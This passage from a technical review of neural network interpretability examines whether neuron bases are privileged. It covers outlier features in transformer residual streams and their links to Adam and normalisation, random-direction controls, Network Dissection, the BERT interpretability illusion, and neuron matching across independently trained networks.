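These experiments show that a basis is privileged in the computational sense, but not whether it is privileged in the other senses. Brown and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights do not end up with the same neurons, even when the networks are very wide. As for concepts, Godfrey and colleagues found that a rotation reduces the number of interpretable units in an image network only when the rotated layer has an activation function.

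### Activations that follow the nonlinearity

If the nonlinearity also explains why activations line up with neurons, then applying it along other axes should make the activations line up with those axes instead. Bird (2025) tested this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* with activation functions that apply tanh along chosen directions instead of the standard coordinates. One small network had a layer of 24 neurons and 48 such directions.

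The method works like a rotating spotlight:

1. Take two of the chosen directions and the plane they span.
2. Rotate a unit vector through a full circle in that plane.
3. At each angle, record the share of activation vectors whose cosine with the rotating vector is at least 0.9, which means that they lie within about 26 degrees of it.
4. Repeat this for every pair of directions.

The share of activations inside the spotlight rises each time it passes one of the chosen directions if activations cluster around them, and stays level if activations are spread evenly across directions.

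Bird applied the method to small autoencoders, which compress images and then reconstruct them. Before training, few activations fell within the spotlight at any angle. After training, the share of activations inside the spotlight rose and fell as it rotated past the chosen directions, and the activations did not cluster around the standard coordinates. In some planes the peaks contained around 90 percent of the data, while in many others the share stayed close to zero, so the activations seem to lie along only some of the available directions.

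Two design choices make the result more convincing. Bird read the activations at a layer with no activation function before it, so tanh could not have pushed them into place directly, and the weights must have learned the arrangement. Bird also used plain gradient descent with momentum and left out normalisation and regularisation, which might have favoured axes of their own. The experiment is good evidence that computational privilege can cause statistical privilege, at least in small networks. Bird acknowledges that clustering along an axis does not by itself mean that the axis stands for a concept, but does report some neurons that respond to a single recognisable category.

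### The residual stream in theory

No nonlinearity acts on the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream one at a time. Each attention or MLP block reads the stream through a matrix *W*ᵢₙ and writes to it through a matrix *W*ₒᵤₜ. Choose any rotation *R*, replace every reading matrix by *W*ᵢₙ*R*ᵀ and every writing matrix by *RW*ₒᵤₜ, and treat the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions in the same way. The stream then holds *Rh* instead of *h*, and each block receives

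(*W*ᵢₙ*R*ᵀ)(*Rh*) = *W*ᵢₙ*h*

which is exactly what it received before. Every MLP neuron has the same value as before, and the model makes the same predictions. Nothing in this computation favors the stream's native basis.

Normalisation complicates the argument. A typical transformer applies LayerNorm to the vector each block takes from the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale and adds a learned constant. Dividing by the vector's overall size privileges no basis, because rotation preserves length. Subtracting the mean removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), which is a special direction but not a coordinate axis. The learned scales, however, act on each coordinate separately, so rotating before scaling usually gives a different result from rotating afterwards. One can avoid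 this by multiplying the scales into the next matrix before rotating. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists these scales, along with an output matrix that the experimenter has frozen, among the few parts of a transformer that adjacent weights cannot simply absorb.

### Outlier coordinates in practice

In 2022 Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported that in large transformers a few residual stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that this was puzzling because, if the stream has no privileged basis, a large feature should point in an arbitrary direction and spread over all *d* coordinates, each getting about 1/√*d* of its length. In their 200-million-parameter model, which has 1,280 coordinates, that is about 3 percent. Yet in a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates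 exceeded an absolute value of 6 somewhere in the test data.

To avoid relying on such a threshold, they measured the kurtosis of all the coordinates of one activation vector and averaged it over many tokens. The previous section instead used excess kurtosis to describe the values of one axis over many inputs. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space look like draws from a Gaussian, and so do those of a sum of random directions. Without a privileged basis, the kurtosis should therefore be about 3, which is an excess kurtosis of about 0. If one coordinate is much larger than all the others, the kurtosis approaches the number of coordinates.

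The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3 in the native basis and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A value above 3 implies a privileged basis in the statistical sense, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features can have Gaussian activations.

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause, so Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that does not subtract the mean and uses a single learned scale for all coordinates. This version gives the same result in every rotated basis. The model performed just as well, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

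Elhage and colleagues next considered rounding as a possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose accuracy when they add values of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features on separate coordinates. To test this, they rotated all the weights of the finished model. The loss changed by much less than it varies between training runs.

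Elhage and colleagues also trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation at every read and write. Both learned as well as the original, and in both the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. After the rotation, in the basis the blocks compute in, the activations of the model with a single shared rotation had heavy tails again, while those of the model with separate rotations had only slight tails. The outliers thus seem to depend on many layers working in the same basis, and the network does not need that common basis to perform well.

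That left Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a language model's weights during training. Elhage and colleagues considered it the strongest remaining operation that depends on the basis, but they had not tested it directly and said there might be a further, unknown cause.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient *G* of the loss from a batch of data and changes the weights by a fixed multiple of it, *W* → *W* − η*G*, where η is the learning rate. If we rotate the weights by *R*, the gradient rotates with them, and the update gives

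*RW* − η*RG* = *R*(*W* − η*G*)

This is a rotated version of the original result. Starting weights drawn from a Gaussian have no preferred direction either. If the architecture also has no preferred direction, every rotation of the final model is equally likely, so the coordinate axes are no more likely than other directions to become special.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight separately, one of its gradient (*m*) and one of the squared gradient (*v*). It changes the weight by

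−η *m* / (√*v* + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones. On the first step, after Adam's standard corrections, *m* equals the gradient and √*v* equals its absolute value, so almost every weight moves by η in one direction or the other.

Adam's step, unlike SGD's, depends on the axes used to describe the weights. If two weights have the gradient (4, 1), then, ignoring the minus sign and the learning rate, SGD moves them along (4, 1) and Adam's first step is (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (3.54, −2.12), so Adam's first step is (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. SGD still moves the weights along (4, 1) in the original axes.

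This shows that Adam can favor the native basis, but not why it makes a few coordinates enormous. The weights that write to the residual stream may be part of the reason. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found that the largest weights in their models acted on the outlier coordinates, so Adam must have given those weights unusually large updates. De Varda and colleagues suggest a related way that coordinates could acquire meaning, though nobody has tested it yet. Adam scales the updates to each MLP output weight separately, so a coordinate may receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons and come to represent what those neurons respond to.

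### Testing the Adam explanation

The most direct test is to train the same model with Adam and with SGD with momentum. In a 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rises above 100 with Adam and stays near 0 with SGD, although SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul and colleagues made the comparison in GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They also designed OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that computes its averages in a different basis from the weights. For each block of weights, it draws a random orthogonal matrix *Q* at the start of training and keeps it fixed. At every step it rotates the gradient by *Q*, applies Adam's formula, and rotates the update back with *Q*ᵀ. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better.

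| Training algorithm | Kurtosis (3 for a Gaussian) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which tracks only squared gradients | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam removes the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity, even though it still scales each rotated coordinate separately. The outliers therefore depend on Adam scaling along the same axes in which the network stores its weights, not on per-coordinate scaling alone.

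But the models in this comparison also used a normalisation layer with a single scale for all coordinates, and they replaced softmax, the function that converts attention scores into weights, with softmax-1. Ordinary softmax makes the weights sum to one, so an attention head must attend to something even when no token is relevant, and it usually attends to the first token. Softmax-1 lets the weights sum to less than one.

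When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but restored ordinary LayerNorm, kurtosis returned to 188. It was 381 with RMSNorm, a common alternative to LayerNorm, when each coordinate had its own scale, and 323 with ordinary softmax. In a small Llama 2-style model, OrthoAdam alone lowered kurtosis on tokens after the first only from 170.0 to 169.5. OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together lowered it to 6.9.

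Either Adam or LayerNorm's per-coordinate scales seems to be enough to produce outliers. Elhage and colleagues showed that outliers can arise without these scales when Adam is the optimiser, and Kaul and colleagues showed that they can also arise with the scales when Adam's averages are computed along other axes. The effect of softmax is harder to explain by symmetry, because softmax acts on attention scores and not on the residual stream's coordinates.

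*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Its measure of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's size over the inputs, and ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to the number of coordinates. Kurtosis rose during training with every common kind of normalisation, including one with no learned scales. Removing the normalisation layers, along with other changes to keep training stable, reduced it greatly. In two 7-billion-parameter models trained with a version of Adam, average kurtosis was over 600 in the one with standard normalisation and below 10 in the one without.

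He and colleagues also varied the training algorithm. Lower learning rates and a larger ε both reduced outliers. The effect of ε fits the symmetry argument, because when ε is large compared with √*v*, Adam's update is nearly proportional to the gradient, as in SGD. They also tried SOAP, which rotates the gradient into axes computed from past gradients and applies Adam's formula there. In a standard model with 125 million parameters, SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 at the same learning rate and slightly improved the model's predictions. They attribute the extreme outliers in large language models to an interaction between normalisation layers and algorithms that scale each weight's update separately.

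### Newer training algorithms

Developers have begun to train large models with Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling each weight's update separately. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that a version of Muon was used to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. If the gradient matrix is *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* have perpendicular unit columns and Σ is diagonal, Muon updates the weights along *UV*ᵀ. Rotating the gradient by *R* replaces *U* with *RU*, so the update becomes *RUV*ᵀ. The update rotates with the gradient, so Muon, like SGD, has no preferred axes.

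Adam does not seem to be the only cause of outliers, because replacing it with Muon did not remove them. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two optimisers on models of 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon.

Muon, as usually applied, leaves two sources of privilege in place. Adam still trains the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, and the normalisation layers still have a separate scale for each coordinate. A model that used Muon for the embeddings too still reached an excess kurtosis of 361. Park and colleagues then kept Adam for the embeddings but placed a learned matrix between them and the residual stream, to spread any outliers in the embeddings over many coordinates. They also gave each normalisation layer a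 single scale. With both changes, excess kurtosis fell to 0.04. They later trained such a model on a trillion tokens, and no outliers developed.

Rotation-friendly algorithms don't always produce the fewest outliers. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six algorithms by the ratio of the largest to the median value in an activation vector. Muon had the lowest ratio, and Shampoo, which like SOAP works in axes computed from gradients, had the highest. This seems to conflict with He and colleagues, who found few outliers with an algorithm closely related to Shampoo. However, the two studies used different measures, architectures and versions of the algorithm, and Vlassis and colleagues found that the ratio rises with the learning rate whatever the algorithm. This unresolved conflict is a reason not to infer the size of outliers from symmetry alone.

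Outliers also take time to settle on particular coordinates. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked outliers while training models with 4-bit arithmetic. Large values moved between coordinates during the first few thousand steps and later stayed on a small, fixed set. The researchers trace them to parts of the architecture, including softmax and the gated nonlinearity inside MLP blocks. That nonlinearity multiplies two projections of the same input, so its output can grow with the square of the input's size. The outliers it produces arise in the MLP activations, where the axes are already computationally privileged.

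### Do outlier coordinates carry concepts?

A coordinate that equals 100 on every token makes the kurtosis of every activation vector high, but carries no information about the input because it never changes. High kurtosis across coordinates is therefore not evidence of a concept. Some real outliers resemble this case. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were large whatever text they gave a model, and they suspect that these coordinates are training artefacts that don't correspond to any meaningful feature. Their finding supports this suspicion but doesn't establish it, because a coordinate can be large on every input and still vary around its average, and that variation could carry a concept.

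Their trained models give firmer evidence that a network can predict equally well without outlier coordinates, even if those coordinates contribute to prediction in networks that have them. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 13.4 with outliers and 13.3 without them.

Storing activations that contain outliers with few bits can ruin a model's performance. This may be because the ordinary values are lost, rather than because the outliers hold vital information. Park and colleagues describe how this happens. A low-precision format has only a few levels, which must be spread widely enough to cover the largest value. If one coordinate is 700 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, a 4-bit format will round all the rest to zero.

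Many of the largest activations occur only at the first token, where they carry little information about the text. In the same 1.4-billion-parameter model from Kaul and colleagues, trained in the ordinary way, the largest activation averaged about 56,800 at the first token and 7,050 at the others. Researchers have linked these values to models' tendency to attend to the first token when no other token is relevant. Park and colleagues' outlier-free model still did this, so the tendency does not require extreme activations.

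De Varda and colleagues found that activations in the residual stream matched linguistic features slightly better in the native basis than after random rotation. They excluded the first token, final punctuation and special tokens, because the huge activations on these tokens had inflated the results. Correlation ignores the mean and scale of an axis, so a coordinate cannot score well just by being large. The result covers all coordinates together and is not specific to the outliers.

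Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, looks for a privileged direction using the model's behaviour rather than its coordinates. The candidate is the output matrix's direction for the token the model is about to predict. This direction changes with the prediction, and it does not depend on the native basis because it rotates with the weights. It lies 84 to 87 degrees from the axes along which activations vary most, but this is weak evidence that it is special, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

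Guda also set aside the prediction direction and scrambled the few remaining directions with the most variance during text generation. This usually changed the text at the first or second token, while scrambling 12 random directions changed it after about 23 tokens on average. The random directions carry much less variance, though, so the size of the disturbance may account for much of the difference.

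Outliers can also distort comparisons between the native basis and its rotations. Suppose one of 1,000 coordinates has a variance of 10,000 and the others have a variance of 1 each. In the native basis, the large coordinate affects only its own axis. After a random rotation, it contributes about 91 percent of the variance of a typical axis, since 10,000/(10,000 + 999) ≈ 0.91. Nearly every rotated axis then mostly tracks that coordinate, which obscures what the others contain. This alone could make the native axes look purer than random ones, regardless of how the network arranges concepts. Rescaling every coordinate to equal variance before rotating would remove this effect.

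## Random directions as a control for the neuron basis

Suppose the ten pictures that most strongly activate a neuron all show dogs, and a researcher concludes that the neuron is dedicated to dogs. The researcher can check this by drawing random directions in the same layer and finding the ten pictures whose activations lie furthest along each one. If these sets are equally coherent, the coherence of the dog pictures is no evidence that the neuron's axis is special. The neuron may still respond to dogs, but the coherence reflects a property of the whole layer.

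If neurons do better than random directions, they are better than typical axes, but they aren't necessarily the best ones. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scored each direction by the similarity of the five images that activated it most strongly. In an early layer of an image network, directions found by clustering the activations scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons.

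### Directions, rotations and projections

Sampling each coordinate from a Gaussian and dividing the resulting vector by its length gives a single random direction. Single directions suit questions about one axis at a time, such as whether people see a pattern in the examples that score highest along it. Two directions drawn this way are not exactly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.04.

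In a full random rotation, each new axis is a random direction, but together the axes preserve all the information in the layer. This makes it the right control for scores that describe a whole layer, such as the number of concepts that have their own axis. Researchers can also rotate the basis partway to see whether a score falls gradually as the rotation increases.

A random projection to fewer dimensions keeps only some of the rotated axes. Projecting 256 dimensions onto 64 keeps a quarter of a vector's squared length on average. If fewer concepts then have their own axis, the cause could be the new directions, the lost information or the smaller number of axes. A projection is therefore a poor control for purity, although it can save computation.

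Other controls randomise something other than the axes, such as the network's weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that sparse autoencoders get similar auto-interpretability scores whether they are trained on a randomised network or a trained one. Randomising the weights tests whether a score depends on what the network has learned, but not whether it depends on the basis.

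### Why random directions look Gaussian

The value of an activation vector *h* along a direction *v* is

*a* = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*_d*h*_d

In a random direction of unit length, each weight typically has a magnitude of about 1/√*d*, so no coordinate dominates the sum. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, independent terms is approximately Gaussian, even if the terms themselves are not.

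Excess kurtosis shows how fast this happens. If the coordinates are independent and have equal variance and the same excess kurtosis κ, then

excess kurtosis of *a* = κ(*v*₁⁴ + *v*₂⁴ + … + *v*_d⁴)

For a random direction, the sum in brackets averages 3/(*d* + 2). If every neuron in a layer of 256 has an excess kurtosis of 50, a random direction has about 0.58, and with 4,096 neurons it has about 0.04. So a rotation can hide rare, strong activations almost completely.

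Real coordinates are not independent, and their variances differ, so activations along random directions can also have heavy tails. This can happen because one coordinate has a huge variance and dominates the sum, or because activation vectors vary in length. If the vectors point in random directions and half are three times as long as the rest, the excess kurtosis along any axis of a large layer is about 1.9. Random directions measured on the same data are therefore a better baseline for neurons than the Gaussian excess kurtosis of zero.

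The top examples for a direction can be coherent even when activations along it are nearly Gaussian. An input reaches the extreme end of a random direction only if it has an unusual combination of values on many coordinates, and inputs that share such a combination are often alike.

### Comparing top images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used this control early, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network had not seen in training and found those with the highest values on a single unit, then did the same for random directions. They made this comparison first in a network trained on handwritten digits and then in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

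The digits that most activated one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those that most activated one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the images that most activated a unit or a random direction also seemed to share a theme. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron basis was no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that the layer's activation space as a whole, rather than its individual units, carried most of the meaning.

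The evidence was a few rows of images, judged by eye. Szegedy and colleagues did not score the rows for coherence or compare them with randomly chosen images. Coherence is also easy to achieve with handwritten digits. For example, one unit's row and one random direction's row both consisted almost entirely of 2s. Szegedy and colleagues noted that this kind of analysis does not explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

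### Counting concepts after a rotation

Bau and colleagues tested the same claim in 2017 with Network Dissection, their overlap test for labeled concepts. Under their first hypothesis, concepts appear along most directions, so rotating the basis should change which concepts the axes match but not how many. Under the second, training aligns concepts with individual units, so rotation should reduce the number of concepts the axes match.

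"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) compares units with random directions in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. It counts the distinct concepts that match at least one of the layer's 256 axes, where a match is an intersection over union above 0.04 between the image regions that activate the axis strongly and those labelled with the concept. A random rotation of the axes reduced the count by 80 percent, and partial rotations reduced it steadily as they grew larger. This fits the hypothesis that training aligns concepts with individual units.

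Changing only the basis reversed the result. At least four out of five concepts that had a detector among the neurons had none among the rotated axes.

The method considers only the high end of each axis, which might put random directions at a disadvantage because their low end can be meaningful too. Counting both ends could at most double the expected number of concepts for random directions, to about 40 percent of the number for the neurons, because the opposite of a random direction is also a random direction.

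In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets. The number of detectors fell in both, but it fell less in the one trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, mostly of single objects. This network had fewer detectors before the rotation.

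The rotation barely affected how well the network could learn from the layer. Zhou and colleagues froze the early layers of an AlexNet, reset the later ones and retrained them. Accuracy reached 51.9 percent with the original activations and 51.7 percent with rotated ones. The rotations in the previous section did much more damage because they came before a ReLU, whereas this one came after it.

### Why the two experiments disagreed

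Szegedy and colleagues looked at a handful of top images and accepted any property the images shared. Bau and colleagues used a stricter test, requiring a match with a labeled concept over the top 0.5 percent of all image positions, so an axis that passes the first test can fail theirs.

Suppose a concept is present in 5 percent of inputs and raises the value along some random direction by one standard deviation. Without the concept, the values are Gaussian. About 15 inputs in a million lie more than 4.5 standard deviations above the concept-free mean, and 78 percent of these contain the concept. Anyone who saw only those inputs would probably call the direction a detector. But only 41 percent of the top 0.5 percent of inputs contain the concept. The intersection over union between that top 0.5 percent and the inputs with the concept is 0.039, which is just below Bau and colleagues' cutoff,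 while a perfect detector would score 0.1.

Zhou and colleagues found that, after rotation, the images that most activated the best direction for "head" looked highly consistent, but the direction matched heads less well over the whole data set than the best single unit did. For most of the concepts they illustrated, the single unit was better on both tests.

The stricter test still depends on the list of labels. But missing labels lower the count for neurons too, so they explain the 80 percent fall only if they lower the count for random directions much more. Human raters also gave the labels some support. For units in this layer that raters considered interpretable, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people.

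### Removing the nonlinearity

If neurons match concepts because a ReLU acts on each of them separately, their advantage over random directions should disappear in a layer without a ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues derived this prediction from the symmetry argument in the previous section and tested it with Network Dissection on three networks trained on ImageNet. In each network, they took activations from the output of a residual block, where the block's result is added to its input.

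| Network | Nonlinearity at the output | Share of axes matching a concept after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | falls |
| modified ResNet-50 | none | stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | none | rises |

The two ResNets are the most informative comparison because they have nearly the same architecture. The result also fits the previous section's experiment with small autoencoders, where activations lined up with whichever directions Bird's nonlinearity acted on.

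But the cause is uncertain. The two networks without a final nonlinearity had far fewer matching axes in every basis, so their counts could not fall as far. The two ResNets also differed in their training, because Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network themselves but downloaded the standard one. ConvNeXt has a different architecture, so its result cannot isolate the effect of the ReLU.

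It is also unclear why the count rises in ConvNeXt. If no basis were special, a rotation should leave the count about the same on average, so the rise suggests that something about the native axes makes them match fewer concepts. A few outlier coordinates may dominate nearly every rotated axis, causing many axes to match the same concept. The share of matching axes would then rise even if the number of distinct concepts did not. This explanation is untested.

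Godfrey and colleagues also rotated a convolutional layer inside the residual blocks. They report a rise for the modified ResNet in the main text, but their appendix seems to show one for the standard ResNet too. If the standard network does show this rise, having a ReLU somewhere in a block is not enough to make every layer in that block favor the native axes.

A ReLU does not guarantee a large number of detectors either. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to an AlexNet with ReLUs, the number of detectors fell significantly, although accuracy was slightly higher. Batch normalisation rescales each unit using its mean and variance over a batch of inputs. They suggest that this makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training.

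A cleaner test would rotate the same trained layer before its ReLU and after it, in separate trials. The ReLU preserves the order of a neuron's positive values, so the neuron's top 0.5 percent of positions would usually be almost the same before and after it. If both rotations lowered the count, the weights must have learned to align concepts with the neurons. If only the later rotation did, the cause would be the way the ReLU cuts off negative values. The present evidence makes the nonlinearity a likely cause of the neurons' advantage in image networks, but does not show how it has this effect or that it is the only cause.

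### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The looser test remained common in research on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model from 2018, and found that an axis can appear to represent a different concept in each data set.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, taken from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final layer's activation vector at the special token that BERT places at the start. They call the vector's 768 coordinates neurons, although no nonlinearity acts on the coordinates individually.

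The sentences that activated coordinate 221 most strongly had different themes in different collections. Among the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear concept and had no reason to doubt it.

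To see how common this was, two people looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the set came from a coordinate, a random direction or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top sentences for a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
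| top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The random sentences, a second control, show that people don't simply find patterns everywhere, so the top sentences along an axis do have something in common. But the top sentences along a random direction have just as much in common, so a pattern is no evidence that a coordinate is special. The samples are small, though, and these numbers are compatible with a true difference of 20 percentage points either way.

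Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **Different data sets occupy different regions.** A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. The extreme end of the same axis therefore falls among different kinds of sentences in each collection.
- **Similar sentences lie close together.** The top sentences along an axis often come from the same neighborhood, so they share a topic even if the topic doesn't become more common along that axis in general. By a measure of how closely the top sentences resembled one another's neighborhoods, axes with a pattern scored 0.026 and those without one scored 0.010.
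- **People sometimes see patterns that are not there.** One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set on average and another found 1.6.

In the Quora collection, the 1 percent of sentences farthest from the others also accounted for 48 percent of the places in the coordinates' top tens. One question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 coordinates. Such outliers can make many axes appear to represent the same thing, but they don't explain the illusion, which persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10 percent of sentences.

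Some directions in BERT keep their meaning across collections of sentences. The researchers divided each coordinate's range into five equal groups of sentences and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of word-coordinate pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9 percent showed it in all four collections, so most trends found in one collection do not generalise, but 1.9 percent is still far more than chance would produce.

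Coordinates and random directions scored equally, as the symmetry argument predicts for a layer without a nonlinearity on each coordinate. This does not prove that BERT's coordinates are arbitrary, because the test relied on top examples. A similar test had failed to distinguish units from random directions in AlexNet, where the count of labeled concepts later found a large difference.

### Newer tests on language and vision models

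Researchers can now generate top examples for a direction instead of searching for them. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that produces activations pointing in a given direction. They tested it on 334 directions built from known concepts by having a second language model pick the right concept from ten options. The second model picked correctly for 96 percent of directions when given the generated texts, and for 61 percent when given the best matches from a search through 10 million tokens.

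This method addresses two of the problems in BERT. The examples no longer have to come from one collection, and the score uses the angle between vectors instead of the size of the projection, so long vectors have no automatic advantage. But the generated texts are less varied than those from a search, and they still reflect the generator's training data. If a generator can write coherent text for almost any direction, coherent text alone would not show that a direction is special, so a comparison with random directions is more necessary.

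Random directions are also a useful control for steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tests 50 random directions in each of three layers of a language model. Depending on the layer, 72, 60 or 40 percent of them had an effect consistent enough to pass the study's stability test. A stable effect is therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningful. The kind of effect was more informative. None of the random directions produced the assistant-like behavior that some of the selected features did, and they almost never produced storytelling, which 15 to 25 percent of the selected features produced.

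Top examples and steering both use single directions. De Varda and colleagues instead rotated whole layers of 12 language models and found a small advantage for the native axes, so the tie in BERT does not seem to hold for language models in general.

No one seems to have published a repeat of Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment on vision transformers. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports more than 15,000 human responses about features in six of these models. It found that models trained for general use were less interpretable than models of the same size trained on labeled images, but it compared models, not bases. It therefore remains unknown whether a rotation would reduce the number of concepts in a vision transformer as much as it did in AlexNet.

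## Whether the same axes recur in independently trained networks and in brains

An axis may look special in one network only by an accident of training. Researchers can check this by training a second network from different random weights. If nothing fixes the axes, the two networks may still learn the same geometry, with the same inputs close together or far apart, but their axes will be oriented differently within it. If the task or architecture fixes the axes, individual neurons in one network should have counterparts in the other. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, call the first possibility the arbitrary basis hypothesis and the second the convergent basis hypothesis.

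### Comparing geometry and comparing axes

Most standard measures of similarity between networks cannot tell these hypotheses apart, because rotation does not change them. Write one network's activations as a matrix *X*, with one row per input and one column per axis. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the Euclidean form of representational similarity analysis (RSA) depend only on the lengths of the rows and the angles between them, which *XX*ᵀ contains. After a rotation *Q*,

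(*XQ*)(*XQ*)ᵀ = *XQQ*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ

so the score stays the same. Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after rotating one set of activations as close as possible to the other, so an extra rotation beforehand makes no difference. Linear regression from one network to the other is more permissive still, since it allows any invertible change of axes.

Researchers often want a similarity measure that is unaffected by rotation. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that two networks can encode the same geometry in different axes, and that requiring unit-to-unit matches would then exaggerate the difference between them. But such a measure provides no evidence about whether the networks share the same axes.

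Axis-by-axis matching depends on the choice of basis. Its strictest form pairs each axis of one network with a different axis of the other so that the average correlation between partners is as high as possible. Rotating the axes can change this average, although renumbering the neurons can't. If two networks differ only by the earlier 45-degree rotation of two independent concepts, their CKA score is a perfect 1, but the best matching has an average correlation of only 0.71. Rotation lowers the correlation more in larger layers. If the axes vary independently and equally, the best match for a randomly rotated axis has a correlation of about 0.3 in a layer of 64 neurons and about 0.06 in a layer of 4,096.

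Strict pairing requires layers of equal size. Khosla and Williams remove this restriction by letting a neuron divide its match among several partners. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron *i* of the first network and neuron *j* of the second, the soft matching score is

*s* = max Σᵢⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ

where the weights *P*ᵢⱼ are never negative. Each of the *N* neurons in the first network has a total weight of 1/*N*, and each of the *M* neurons in the second has a total of 1/*M*. When the layers are equally large, the best solution is an ordinary one-to-one matching. Soft matching distance uses the same weights but adds up squared distances between responses instead of correlations.

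A simpler method, semi-matching, pairs each neuron with its best match, even if that match is already paired with another neuron. This favors wide layers. Khosla and Williams describe two three-neuron networks with nothing in common and a six-neuron network that contains the neurons of both. Under semi-matching, each small network matches the large one perfectly, although the small networks score 0 with each other. Soft matching gives each small network a score of 0.5 with the large one.

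A high matching score is still weak evidence of shared axes, because two networks whose activations vary along only a few shared directions will score well in almost any basis. A drop in the score after rotating one network's axes is stronger evidence, because the rotation leaves the network's geometry unchanged. Khosla and Williams rotate the axes gradually, much as Bau and colleagues did in Network Dissection. A rotation of a large space consists of turns in separate planes, and the partial rotation *Q*^α turns each plane through a fraction α of its full angle, taking the axes from native at α = 0 to random at α = 1.

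### Matching neurons across vision networks

Khosla and Williams applied this test to convolutional networks that classify small photographs. They compared two copies of ResNet20 trained from different random weights, then ResNet20 with another architecture, VGG16, and then networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. In every comparison, the soft matching score was highest in the native basis and fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This supports the convergent basis hypothesis, although the matched neurons were far from identical. They add that most neurons in hidden layers have no evident meaning, so a neuron can recur without matching a human concept.

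Brown and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in the same year. They paired the neurons of two ResNet20 networks one to one and made the networks up to 32 times wider. Match scores stayed almost constant as width increased, well below the 1 that would indicate a perfect match. One might expect them to improve, because two random initialisations would be equivalent in an infinitely wide network. Except at the narrowest widths, trained networks matched each other less well than untrained ones did.

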